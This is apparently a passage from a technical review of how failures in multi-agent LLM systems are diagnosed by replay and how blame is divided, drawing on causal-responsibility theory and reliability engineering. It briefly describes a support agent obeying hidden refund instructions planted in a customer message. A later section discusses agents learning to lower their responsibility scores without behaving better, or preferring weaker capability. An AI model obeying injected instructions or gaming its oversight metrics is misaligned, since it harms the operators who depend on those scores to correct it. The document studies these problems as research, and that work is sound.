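DoVer tests its diagnoses of a failed run by intervening in the run. It splits the log wherever the system made a new plan, and a language model proposes which step was faulty in each part. The model then rewrites the orchestrator's plan or its instruction to another agent, and the system resumes the run from that point with the edit in place. Ma and colleagues count the diagnosis as supported if the run now succeeds, and as refuted if it fails even though the agents followed the edit.

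The edits rescued 18% of failed runs on one set of web tasks, 28% on a set of general assistant tasks and 49% on a set of maths problems. On the first two sets, the tests could support or refute 30% to 60% of the diagnoses. Sometimes several different edits each rescued the same run, as in the table above, so Ma and colleagues judge their system by whether it repairs the run rather than by whether it finds the labelled step.

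Neither outcome of such a test is conclusive. A correct diagnosis can look wrong if a second error is enough to make the run fail, and a wrong diagnosis can look right if the run would have recovered anyway.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much failures change from run to run. They collected 536 failures on web tasks from three multi-agent frameworks and reran the tasks from the start at temperature 0. Only 68% of the reruns ended in the same failure. The best method that restarted the whole task repaired 6.9% of failures within three attempts, so roughly a quarter of the reruns must have failed in some new way. A single targeted correction, with all earlier steps kept as recorded, repaired 20.2%. When the earlier steps were kept but nothing was corrected, the original failure recurred only 81% of the time.

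Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for lucky recoveries with a placebo. Their test uses single agents that do office work for a simulated online shop. A second model reads a failed run and chooses one step t and one replacement action a′. The simulator restores the shop to its state before step t and carries out a′, and the original agent continues from there five times. It also continues five times after its own original action a_t. The score is

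repair(t, a′) = success rate after a′ − success rate after a_t

The diagnosing model cannot slip the agent advice, because the simulator discards or shortens any free text in the replacement.

The placebo makes a large difference. When Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and replayed the agent's own action, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. A diagnosis that changed nothing would have got credit for all these successes without a placebo, but with it, the random choice scored −0.6 points. Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, at +51.3 points, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

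One run shows why the placebo has to start from the same step. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent an inadequate e-mail at step 43 of 44. These are some of the corrections that the models proposed:

| Correction | Success after correction | Success after original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a better e-mail (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
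| Step 34: look up a particular order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 42: change the amount of a refund (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Replaying step 42 unchanged often led to success because the agent wrote a new e-mail, while replaying step 43 sent the same bad e-mail again.

Five continuations are too few to settle a single case. A result of 5 out of 5 against 1 out of 5 is barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.048), and 3 out of 5 against 0 out of 5 is not significant (p = 0.17). The benchmark can use so few because it averages over 62 runs, but a developer investigating one run would need more at each suspected step.

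Repairing a run also differs from finding the original cause of its failure. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy and correcting the refund can both rescue the run, and both get full credit. But always correcting the last step doesn't work well. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 when it had to do so.

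The same model was worse at stopping failures as they happened. Canale and Soulis had models watch runs in progress, without knowing how they would end, and replace at most one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower on the same 62 failures than when it diagnosed them afterwards. It tended to intervene early by making the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The three other models that did both tasks showed no significant difference.

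### Resampling and the latest step that matters

DoVer and ReplayRCA both need a person or model to write a correction. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses resampling instead, as C3 does for training. For each step, the method keeps all earlier actions as recorded, has the agent decide that step again and lets the run continue. It repeats this several times and measures the step's effect as the resulting fall in the failure rate.

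Resampling one step also resamples everything after it. In the example with the two checkers, resampling R rescues the report 90% of the time even though R did nothing wrong, because C1 then reads the draft again. R, W and C1 all have an effect of 0.9, so the size of the effect doesn't show which of them mattered.

Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Resampling a later step no longer saves the run. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains hidden instructions to issue a full refund, and a support agent obeys. The step that calls the refund tool only carries out a decision made in the step before, so resampling it changes nothing, and Shah's rule selects the earlier step.

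In the checkers example, the decisive error was W's draft, but the rule selects C1, the last point at which a fresh attempt could have helped. Chen and colleagues would probably choose C2, the last point at which a working checker would have helped, because they place a failure where the last agent responsible for catching it missed its chance. A developer who repaired only C1 would still have a writer that always makes mistakes and a checker that never finds them.

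The selected step can also depend on how many reruns the developer does. If intervening at a late step would save the run once in twenty attempts, ten reruns will probably miss this, but several hundred will detect it and lead the developer to select a later step.

### Failures that need two errors

Some runs fail only because two things went wrong. Suppose an agent makes two independent choices, each with a 30% chance of being bad, and the run fails only if both are bad. If we keep one bad choice from a failed run and have the agent make the other again, the failure rate falls from 1 to 0.3, so each choice has an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, more than the total failure rate of 1. If bad choices were very rare, each effect would be close to 1 and each choice would look fully responsible.

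The Shapley value divides the credit by treating the choices as players. A choice "joins" when the method holds it at its recorded value, and v is the failure rate. With neither choice held, v = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With one held, v = 0.3, and with both held, v = 1. The first choice therefore gets

φ = ½ [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

The two choices get 0.455 each, which adds up to 0.91, the difference between the recorded failure and the usual failure rate. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these choices and close to zero for a third, irrelevant step. Its three estimates added up to 0.909.

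The result is quite different if either bad choice alone is enough to make the run fail:

| | Both errors needed | Either error enough |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting one choice | rescues the run | doesn't rescue the run |
| Effect of resampling from the first choice on | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Effect of resampling the second choice | 0.70 | 0 |
| Step chosen by Shah's rule | second | first |
| Shapley value of each choice | 0.455 | 0.245 |

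When the failure requires both errors, the decisive error is the first one, since correcting it is enough to prevent the failure, but Shah's rule selects the second. When either error is enough to cause the failure, no single correction prevents it, so there is no decisive error in Zhang and colleagues' sense. For such cases, Wang and colleagues define the decisive error as the one whose correction reduces the failure most, but this doesn't separate two equally bad errors. Shapley values are more useful to a developer here because they show that there are two errors to fix.

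Shah tested both methods only on small synthetic models with known answers, which is a sensible first check. Computing the Shapley value requires holding a later action fixed while an earlier one changes. This is harmless when the choices are independent, but in a team of agents it could mean keeping a checker's comments on a paragraph that the writer no longer wrote. The synthetic tests can't show how much such mismatches would distort the scores in real teams.

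### Whether the replay is faithful

All of these tests assume that the restored run is the same as the original up to the change. For this to be true, Luan and colleagues say the software must behave identically when it receives the recorded model and tool results, and anything outside the software that affects the run must be reset, isolated or restored. Their system checks each request against the record during replay and stops if a request differs.

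The most obvious obstacle is actions with outside effects, such as an e-mail already sent to a customer. Shah leaves tools with such effects out of scope and uses imitations. Canale and Soulis use a simulated shop, where they can repeat every recorded action and check that every response is identical before changing anything.

The models also add randomness, even at temperature 0. Shah attributes this partly to hosted-model providers processing requests in batches of varying size. A model on the developer's own machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed, replayed exactly. With a hosted model, the developer has to repeat the continuation and compare success rates.

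Hidden state is harder to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state and continued the run with a fixed program instead of a language model. The restored run differed from the original for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Yet five copies restored from the same snapshot always matched each other, so a developer who compared only the copies would have thought the replay was exact.

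The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that too, all 24 states matched the original. The final grade was the same in every run, with or without the fix, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not show that the mismatch would lead to a wrong diagnosis.

A November 2026 paper calls for anyone who attributes a failure to something earlier in a run to report a measured "replay certificate", the rate at which restored runs agree with the original when nothing has been changed. It reports finding no such measurement in earlier work, including DoVer, *Who&When Pro* and *Causal Agent Replay*. It also describes *Who&When Pro*'s objection to AgenTracer, which is that regenerating the whole run lets the part before the planted error change, so the error may no longer be the only difference.

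*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) shows that the answer also depends on what one compares. Liu and Lu replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched in their printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised this to 68, but most of the additional 26 runs had differed only in the text of login tokens. When Liu and Lu ignored printed output, the two methods differed on just four runs.

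Even a run that passes all three checks can behave differently afterwards. Liu and Lu reconstructed one such run in both ways, then logged out and tried to use a login token from early in the run. The token worked in one reconstruction but not in the other. Logging out cancelled the early token only if it was the same as the agent's current token, which depended on the random numbers. A correction that relied on this token would succeed in one replay and fail in the other. Liu and Lu did not measure how often this happens with real corrections.

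### Correlating steps with failure

A developer who can't restore a run can repeat the whole task many times and look for steps that are common in failures and rare in successes. This technique, called spectrum analysis, is an established way to find bugs in ordinary software. Ma and colleagues note that Ge and colleagues applied it to multi-agent systems in 2025.

A common formula for the suspicion score of a step is

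suspicion = f / √(F · n)

where F is the number of failed runs, n is the number of runs that contain the step, and f is the number of failed runs that contain it. The score is 1 for a step that occurs in every failure and no success.

Suppose the team with the dead checker runs 100 times and fails 10 times. "C1 approves the draft" occurs in exactly the 10 failed runs, so its score is 10/√(10 × 10) = 1. "W writes an error" and "C2 approves the draft" occur in all 100 runs, so each scores 10/√(10 × 100) = 0.32. Harmless steps that occur in every run, such as R sending its sources, also score 0.32.

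Like resampling, spectrum analysis can therefore find C1's occasional lapse but misses the faults of W and C2, which are present every time. Correcting W's draft or C2's verdict and continuing the run would reveal those faults.

Correlation can also give a high score to a step that didn't cause the failure, a mistake that replay avoids. If W apologises to the user whenever a report turns out to be wrong, the apology gets a score of 1, although stopping it would not prevent any of the failures. Language models also rarely repeat a message word for word, so somebody has to decide which messages in different runs count as the same step. Since only about two-thirds of Luan and colleagues' reruns ended in the original failure, the failures being counted may have several unrelated causes. The scores are better suited to finding common weaknesses across many runs, or to choosing which steps to correct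 first, than to explaining why a particular run failed.

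## From causal effect to responsibility

A removal score measures an effect, but researchers often treat these scores as measures of responsibility. For example, *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses Shapley values for "fair responsibility allocation". *AUDITA* (2026) grades attribution methods by how far their results are from a true responsibility profile. For its simulated robot incidents, it derives this profile by rerunning each incident with something changed.

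In the psychological theories that *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises, someone can cause an outcome without being responsible for it, and can be responsible without deserving blame.

### The but-for test

Lawyers start from the but-for test, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the action. Leave-one-out applies this test to an agent by checking whether the outcome still happens when the agent is removed.

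The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the outcome. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern give the example of a candidate who wins an election 11–0. No single vote made a difference, so by this test no voter caused the victory. In another example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the test too. The two healthy checkers in the running example are like the voters, because neither checker's flag is a but-for cause of the correct report.

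### Halpern and Pearl's repair

Halpern and Pearl (2001), in *Causes and Explanations*, repaired the test by allowing changes to other facts before applying it. They describe a situation with variables, such as what each agent does, and equations that determine each variable from the others. An action is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The action and the outcome both happened.
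2. There is some change to the other variables (a contingency) under which the outcome depends on the action. If the action stays as it was, the outcome must still happen under this contingency, even after one restores any variables between the action and the outcome to their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the action meets condition 2.

If five of the eleven voters had switched sides, the vote would have been 6–5 and each of the six majority votes would have been decisive. Every voter is therefore a cause of the 11–0 victory. Likewise, C1's flag is a cause of the correct report, because the report would have depended on that flag if C2 had stayed silent.

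The second half of condition 2 separates causes from unused backups. If Suzy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy's throw. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed while Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle stays whole even if Billy throws, so his throw is not a cause. C2 would be an unused backup like Billy if it read the draft only after C1 had found the error and W had fixed it. The result depends on the model, because both children's throws are causes in a cruder model with no variables for which rock hits.

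According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Halpern and Pearl's definitions are by far the most influential accounts of causation, and dozens of papers have tried to improve on them. The definitions can give the wrong answer when agents respond to each other. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives an example in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water, and an assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. Under all three versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have worked if the poison had stayed there. But the assassin would have seen the antidote in the wine and poisoned the water. Replaying a run with a later agent's message held fixed can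 lead to the same mistake.

Triantafyllou and colleagues' own definition excludes the bodyguard, because changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim. They tested it on simulations of the card game Goofspiel. Correcting for this problem and a related one changed the players' degrees of responsibility, with the maximum total change ranging from 50% to 112% depending on the scoring method.

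### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern turned the definition into a number. An agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on the agent's action. An agent whose action is not a cause gets 0. In the 11–0 election, five other votes have to change, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1.

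These are the degrees in the running example for a correct report and for a report whose error both checkers missed:

| Agent | Correct report, both checkers work | Correct report, C2 dead | Error that both checkers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| C2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The degrees in the first column add up to 3, so they are not shares of a total. Chockler and Halpern suggest using degrees to measure fault tolerance, since a component with a degree of 1 is critical. C1's rise from 1/2 to 1 means it no longer has a backup.

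Some evidence suggests that people judge responsibility in a similar way. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which Chockler and Halpern's model predicted people's judgements of group members better than a simple counterfactual model did. But the measure is coarse. A voter who decides an election 1–0 and a voter in a 100–99 majority both have a degree of responsibility of 1, although the second shares the decision with 99 others.

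### Why success and failure differ

When both checkers flag an error, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for catching it. One flag is enough to stop the error, so removing one checker's flag would change the outcome only if the other's were already gone. Each has a degree of 1 for an error they both miss, because either could have stopped it alone. With ten checkers, each would have a degree of 1/10 for an error they all caught, but still 1 for an error they all missed.

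Removing a checker can't show that it was responsible for missing an error, because the report is just as wrong without the checker. Each checker's leave-one-out score for the failed run is therefore 0, even though each has a degree of responsibility of 1. We can detect that responsibility only by correcting the checker's verdict.

The law doesn't always divide responsibility between sufficient causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns each child a responsibility of 1/2. But under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money.

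### What an agent could have known

Degrees of responsibility assume that all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent knew before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and none of them knows which one has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

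Suppose, unlike in the running example, that only one draft in five contains an error. C1 believes that C2 catches 95% of errors, and approves a draft without noticing its error. Given what C1 believed before the report went out, its approval had a 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 chance of letting an error through, so its blame is 0.01. If C2 was dead and C1 should have known it, C1's blame is 0.2. C1's blame is 1 if judged by what everyone knows after the error has gone out. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories have used all three standpoints. For example, the law may consider what a doctor should have known when they prescribe a drug without checking for a well-documented danger.

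The best evidence of what a language-model agent could have known is the text it received. Assigning blame in this sense therefore requires a trace that includes each agent's input. Someone must also decide what the agent should have checked.

### Blame for what a group failed to do

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start from an earlier measure for individuals, which also considers the cost of acting differently:

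blame = δ · (N − c)/N

Here δ is how much less likely the agent believed an alternative action would have made the outcome, c is the extra cost of that alternative, and N sets how much that cost excuses the agent. If the agent had several alternatives, its blame is the highest value that any of them gives.

This measure fails for groups. Suppose 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish and concludes that restraint is pointless. For each fisherman, δ is close to 0, so by this measure nobody is to blame, although together they destroyed the stock.

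Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask what the group could have achieved by coordinating, and how difficult that would have been. For example, the fishermen might have installed sensors to monitor catches. If they had no common language, coordinating would have been very difficult and the group's blame would be low. Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members. Under this method, an agent's share never falls when its contribution to every group's blame rises.

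They illustrate this with a committee of seven that rejects a bill everyone wanted to pass, because five members vote no for private reasons. One of the five believes that each of the others has a 60% chance of voting yes and that pressure from colleagues could raise this chance. Her blame is 0.073, out of 0.390 for the group. It would be 0.120 if changing her vote cost 500 instead of 2,000. A member with the same beliefs who votes yes still gets 0.022, presumably because she could have put pressure on the others.

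The same reasoning applies to the sepsis program in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, because the team could have arranged for someone to run the missing test.

Not everyone accepts that a group's blame can be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a definite share of each.

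### Blame over a series of decisions

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study teams that make many decisions in a row. They seek to explain a team's shortfall, which is the expected reward of the best possible joint behaviour minus that of the team's actual behaviour. For each group of agents S, they compute Δ_S, the amount S could have gained by switching to its best behaviour while everyone else carried on as before. This calculation replaces the group's behaviour with the best available alternative rather than removing the agents.

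They compare several ways of turning these amounts into blame. The simplest blames each agent for what it could have gained alone. The Shapley and Banzhaf values average each agent's contribution over groups. Their own proposal, average participation, divides each group's Δ_S equally among the members who could have made a difference to some group, then averages over all non-empty groups.

| Property | Gain alone | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
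|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total blame never exceeds the shortfall | no | yes | no | yes |
| Total blame equals the shortfall | no | yes | no | weaker version |
| Agents with equal effects get equal blame | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Agents that could not have helped get none | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Blame never rises when an agent improves the team's result | yes | no | no | weaker version |

No method can have all of the last four properties. The proof uses two agents that each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns 0 if both choose 0, 0.9 if either chooses 1, and 2 otherwise.

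Suppose both agents choose 0. The shortfall is 2, and either agent could have removed it by choosing 2, so each has a Shapley blame of 1. If the first agent switches to 1, the team's reward rises to 0.9. The second agent can no longer make any difference, so the first agent is blamed for the whole remaining shortfall of 1.1, and its blame has increased because it improved the team's reward.

Average participation lowers the first agent's blame from 1 to 0.73 but leaves 0.37 of the shortfall unassigned. It doesn't always reward improvement either. If choosing 1 had earned only 0.1, the first agent's blame would have risen to 1.27.

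The problem can affect a safeguard. In one simulation, an agent moves across a grid with hazards, and an overseer can override its moves for a small penalty. The overseer uses a model of the agent to decide when to intervene. The overseer's Shapley blame was not lowest when this model was accurate, so an overseer that tried to minimise its blame would have had a reason to use an inaccurate model.

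All of these methods need each agent's policy, the probability that it takes each action in each situation. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly for a language model. When Triantafyllou and colleagues put estimated policies directly into the Shapley formula, the results typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew as the estimates became more uncertain.

Triantafyllou and colleagues' remedy is to give each agent the lowest blame that any plausible set of policies would imply. They call this requirement Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. It never over-blames anyone, but it assigns less total blame as uncertainty grows. The method based on what each agent could have gained alone assigned no blame even at fairly low uncertainty. They warn that too little blame can encourage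 bad behaviour.

### Scores and duties

In the table of degrees, R has a degree of 1 for the faulty report even if its sources were perfect, because no report would have gone out without them. This degree doesn't reflect that R did its job and the checkers didn't.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use a traffic accident to illustrate an objection to their own approach. One driver runs a stop sign but could not have prevented the crash. The other obeys every rule but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. A score based on outcomes assigns more blame to the second driver, who obeyed the law. They reply that judging by outcomes and judging by rules should complement each other. Friedenberg and Halpern also leave legal norms out of their definition and name them as future work.

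One version of Halpern and Pearl's framework partly addresses this by considering only "allowable" settings, to exclude unreasonable alternatives. A developer could allow each agent only two actions, the one it took and the one its role required. For R these are the same, so R is no longer a cause of the faulty report, while W and both checkers keep their degrees of 1. Someone still has to decide what each role requires, as Chen and colleagues did for their verifier.

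This rule also clears the driver who obeyed the law, because speeding isn't allowable. But it assigns no responsibility to the driver who ran the stop sign, since stopping would not have prevented the crash. Likewise, the dead checker C2 fails to do its job on every draft, but the rule assigns it no responsibility for any outcome until C1 misses an error. To find out whether C2 is doing its job, a developer has to compare its verdicts with what its role requires, even when the report is correct.

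### People who are missing from the list of agents

In Friedenberg and Halpern's models, each action belongs to a listed agent, and everything other than those agents' actions is background. Only listed agents can receive blame. If a person who isn't on the list broke C2's instructions, the model can't assign them any blame, and a rule that distributes the total blame will divide their share among the agents.

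Suppose C1 misses an error and C2 approves the draft. The failure would not have happened if any one of W, C1 or C2 had acted correctly, so each has a Shapley blame of 1/3. If we include the person who edited C2's instructions, and assume that C2 could only follow them, C2's share falls to 0 and the editor gets 1/3, even though the run is the same.

The formal reply is to treat people as agents too. One can define alternatives to the editor's action and measure its effect by rerunning the team with the correct instructions. One could also add the manager who decided not to test the checkers. These calculations can be used to divide blame among the people included, but not to decide whom to include.

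### Agents that learn to manage their scores

Agents rewarded for low responsibility scores, whether by training or by an operator, may learn to lower their scores without behaving better. Triantafyllou and colleagues' 2022 paper describes how this could happen with Chockler and Halpern's measure. An assassin who poisons a victim's water has a degree of responsibility of 1. But if the assassin would have poisoned it at the next opportunity had he not done so at the first, two actions have to change for the victim to survive, and the degree falls to 1/2. A writer agent's score could fall in the same way if it would add a false claim to the next draft whenever it left the claim out of this one. Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by not counting changes to the agent's own other actions, which makes the assassin's degree 1 in both cases.

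An agent may also gain by being less capable. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Mu and Najib compute Shapley values from the chance of a crash when some cars act as they did and the others do their best to prevent it. This chance is 1 if both act as they did, 0.6 if only the first does, 0.2 if only the second does, and 0.12 if neither does. The first car's responsibility is

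½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

and the second's is 0.24. The first car has more because it was better able to stop. The remaining 0.12 is a risk that neither could have avoided.

By the same formula, the first car's responsibility would be only 0.32 if its brakes were as bad as the second's. The second car's responsibility would rise to 0.32, so the total would fall from 0.88 to 0.64. The difference of 0.24 would count as unavoidable unless the model also included whoever fitted the brakes. Mu and Najib also analyse agents that weigh their responsibility against their reward when they choose how to act, and such an agent might prefer the worse brakes if it could choose them.

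## Importance measures from reliability engineering

Reliability engineers have scored the parts of machines since the late 1960s, usually to decide which parts to improve, which to test most often and which can safely get less attention. Many of these scores are removal scores in a different notation, but their calculations start from how often each part fails.

### Structure functions, path sets and cut sets

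A structure function, written φ, gives the state of a system (1 if it works, 0 if it has failed) from the states of its components. For the original running example it is

φ = R · W · (C1 + C2 − C1 · C2)

where each letter is 1 if that agent works and 0 if it has failed. This is the outcome function v(S) again, with "working" in place of "present". Szajowski and Średnicka (2021), in *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*, list other terms that game theorists and reliability engineers use for the same things. A player is a component, for example, and a winning coalition is a path set.

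A path set is a group of components that keeps the system working even if all the others fail. A cut set is a group whose failure makes the system fail even if all the others work. Either kind of set is minimal if it no longer qualifies when any member is removed. The team has two minimal path sets, one made up of R, W and C1 and the other of R, W and C2. Its minimal cut sets, as before, are R alone, W alone, and the two checkers together.

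Either list is enough to reconstruct φ. According to *A measure of the importance of roads based on topography* (2021), which applies these methods to the streets of a Polish town, a system works if all the members of at least one minimal path set work. Equivalently, it works if at least one member of every minimal cut set works. The rule for cut sets gives

φ = R · W · [1 − (1 − C1)(1 − C2)]

which multiplies out to the formula above. Engineers look first at the smallest cut sets, because a cut set with one member is a component with no backup.

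### From component failures to a failure rate

Now suppose that each agent sometimes fails. W makes an error in 10% of drafts, and each checker independently misses 10% of errors. R fails in 2% of runs in a way that no downstream agent can detect, for instance by relying on a convincing forgery.

W now fails by writing an error instead of writing nothing. W is no longer a cut set by itself, since a working checker will catch its error. The minimal cut sets are {R} and {W, C1, C2}.

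Engineers draw such a system as a fault tree. *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a diagram in which component failures, called basic events, pass through gates to a single "top event", the failure of the system. An AND gate fails if all its inputs fail, an OR gate if at least one does, and a voting gate if at least a set number do. Here the top event is that a bad report goes out. The OR gate below it has two inputs, R's failure and an AND gate that fails if W makes an error and both checkers miss it.

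If the failures are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities. For an OR gate, one multiplies the probabilities that each input does not fail, and subtracts the result from 1:

uncaught error: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

bad report: 1 − (1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.001) = 0.02098

The team therefore sends out an uncaught error in 0.1% of runs and a bad report of either kind in 2.098%.

This gate-by-gate arithmetic is correct only if each basic event appears once in the tree. If W and C1 ran on the same server, a server outage would appear under both. Software handles this by calculating the top event's probability with and without the outage, then averaging the two results, weighted by how likely the outage is. Basgöze and colleagues tested their program on trees with up to 1,567 basic events.

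### Four ways to score a component

Let F be the system's present failure probability. Let F(i failed) be its failure probability if component i has certainly failed, and F(i perfect) if component i never fails. Four common measures compare these three numbers:

- Birnbaum importance is F(i failed) − F(i perfect).
- Risk achievement worth (RAW) is F(i failed) / F, the factor by which risk would rise if the component failed.
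- Risk reduction worth (RRW) is F / F(i perfect), the factor by which risk would fall if the component became perfect.
- Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is [F − F(i perfect)] / F, the share of present risk that would disappear if the component became perfect.

FV equals 1 − 1/RRW, so the two measures always rank components in the same order. Engineers often estimate FV by adding the probabilities of the cut sets that contain the component and dividing by the total risk, which gives almost the exact value when failures are rare.

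Birnbaum importance is also the probability that the other components are in a state where the system works only if this one does. Szajowski and Średnicka calculate it for three components that work 95%, 99% and 96% of the time. If the system needs all three, the least reliable component has the highest importance (0.9504, against 0.912 and 0.9405). If any one is enough, the most reliable component has the highest importance (0.002, against 0.0004 and 0.0005), because the other two are the pair most likely to fail together.

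Risk achievement worth is a leave-one-out test written as a ratio. If the team's success rate is v(N), its failure rate is 1 − v(N), so

RAW_i = [1 − v(N without i)] / [1 − v(N)] = 1 + LOO_i / [1 − v(N)]

The stand-in has to behave like the failed component. A failed checker lets errors through, so a developer measuring its RAW has to replace its verdict with an approval. RAW is undefined if the full team always succeeds, as in the earlier version of the example, because the denominator is then 0.

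These are the scores for the team with probabilities. W and the two checkers have equal scores because each fails 10% of the time and they cause a bad report only when all three fail.

| | R, all failures | W, C1 or C2, all failures | W, C1 or C2, uncaught errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present failure rate | 2.098% | 2.098% | 0.1% |
| If the agent fails every time | 100% | 2.98% | 1% |
| If the agent never fails | 0.1% | 2% | 0% |
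| Birnbaum importance | 0.999 | 0.0098 | 0.01 |
| Risk achievement worth | 47.7 | 1.42 | 10 |
| Risk reduction worth | 21.0 | 1.05 | infinite |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 0.952 | 0.047 | 1 |

### What the ratio shows about a checker

Removing a checker lowers the share of reports without an uncaught error from 99.9% to 99%. That gives a leave-one-out score of only 0.9 points, which is smaller than the noise in most of the experiments on agent teams. But readers would receive ten times as many reports with an uncaught error, and the checker's risk achievement worth (RAW) of 10 shows this increase directly.

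The ratio is informative only if the developer counts the right failures. When all failures count, the leave-one-out score is nearly the same (0.88 points), but the RAW drops to 1.42. The checker is as good as before, but R's failures, which no checker can detect, make up about 95% of the total and lower the ratio. A safeguard therefore needs to be scored on the harm it guards against. The scores for all failures are still the right ones for deciding where improvement would help most, which here is R.

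Counting only uncaught errors also makes the effect easier to detect. In 1,000 runs with both checkers and 1,000 with one disabled, a developer should expect about 1 and 10 uncaught errors, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.01). The expected counts for all failures are about 21 and 30, a gap that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.26).

However, the ratio is hard to measure when failures are rare. There is a 37% chance that the 1,000 runs with both checkers contain no uncaught errors, in which case the developer can't calculate a ratio. A fault tree avoids this problem because the developer can measure W's error rate and each checker's miss rate separately, where failures are common enough to measure, and then multiply the rates. This calculation assumes that the checkers miss errors independently.

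### The Shapley value as a reliability measure

In 1975 Barlow and Proschan proposed scoring a component by the probability that its failure is the one that brings the system down. *Computing System Signatures Through Reliability Functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012) explains that this score equals the Shapley value if the components' lifetimes are independent and follow the same continuous distribution.

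The two are equal because under these conditions every order of failure is equally likely. Reversing an order of failure gives an order in which the team could assemble, and the component whose failure brings the system down is the one whose arrival makes the system work. In the original running example, C1's failure brings the system down only if C2 fails first and C1 second. This happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so C1's score is 1/12, which is also its Shapley value.

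A formula by Owen, after whom the Owen value is named, connects this score to Birnbaum's. Suppose every agent works with the same probability x. The outcome depends on C1 when R and W work and C2 doesn't, so C1's Birnbaum importance is x²(1 − x). The Shapley value is the average of this over all values of x from 0 to 1:

∫₀¹ x²(1 − x) dx = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

If x is 1/2, all combinations of the other agents are equally likely. Birnbaum importance is then the share of those combinations in which C1 makes a difference, which is the Banzhaf value. If x is 1, the other agents always work, and Birnbaum importance is the leave-one-out score. All three scores from cooperative game theory are therefore Birnbaum importance under different assumptions about how reliable the agents are:

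| Probability that each agent works | R or W | C1 or C2 | Name of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | leave-one-out |
| 0.95 | 0.948 | 0.045 | none |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 | Banzhaf |
| average from 0 to 1 | 5/12 | 1/12 | Shapley |

At 95% reliability, R matters 21 times as much as a checker. The ratio is only 5 under the Shapley value and 3 under the Banzhaf value, because both give a lot of weight to situations where several agents are down at once. A developer who knows roughly how reliable the agents are can calculate importance at that reliability instead of using either average.

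### When some failure orders are more likely

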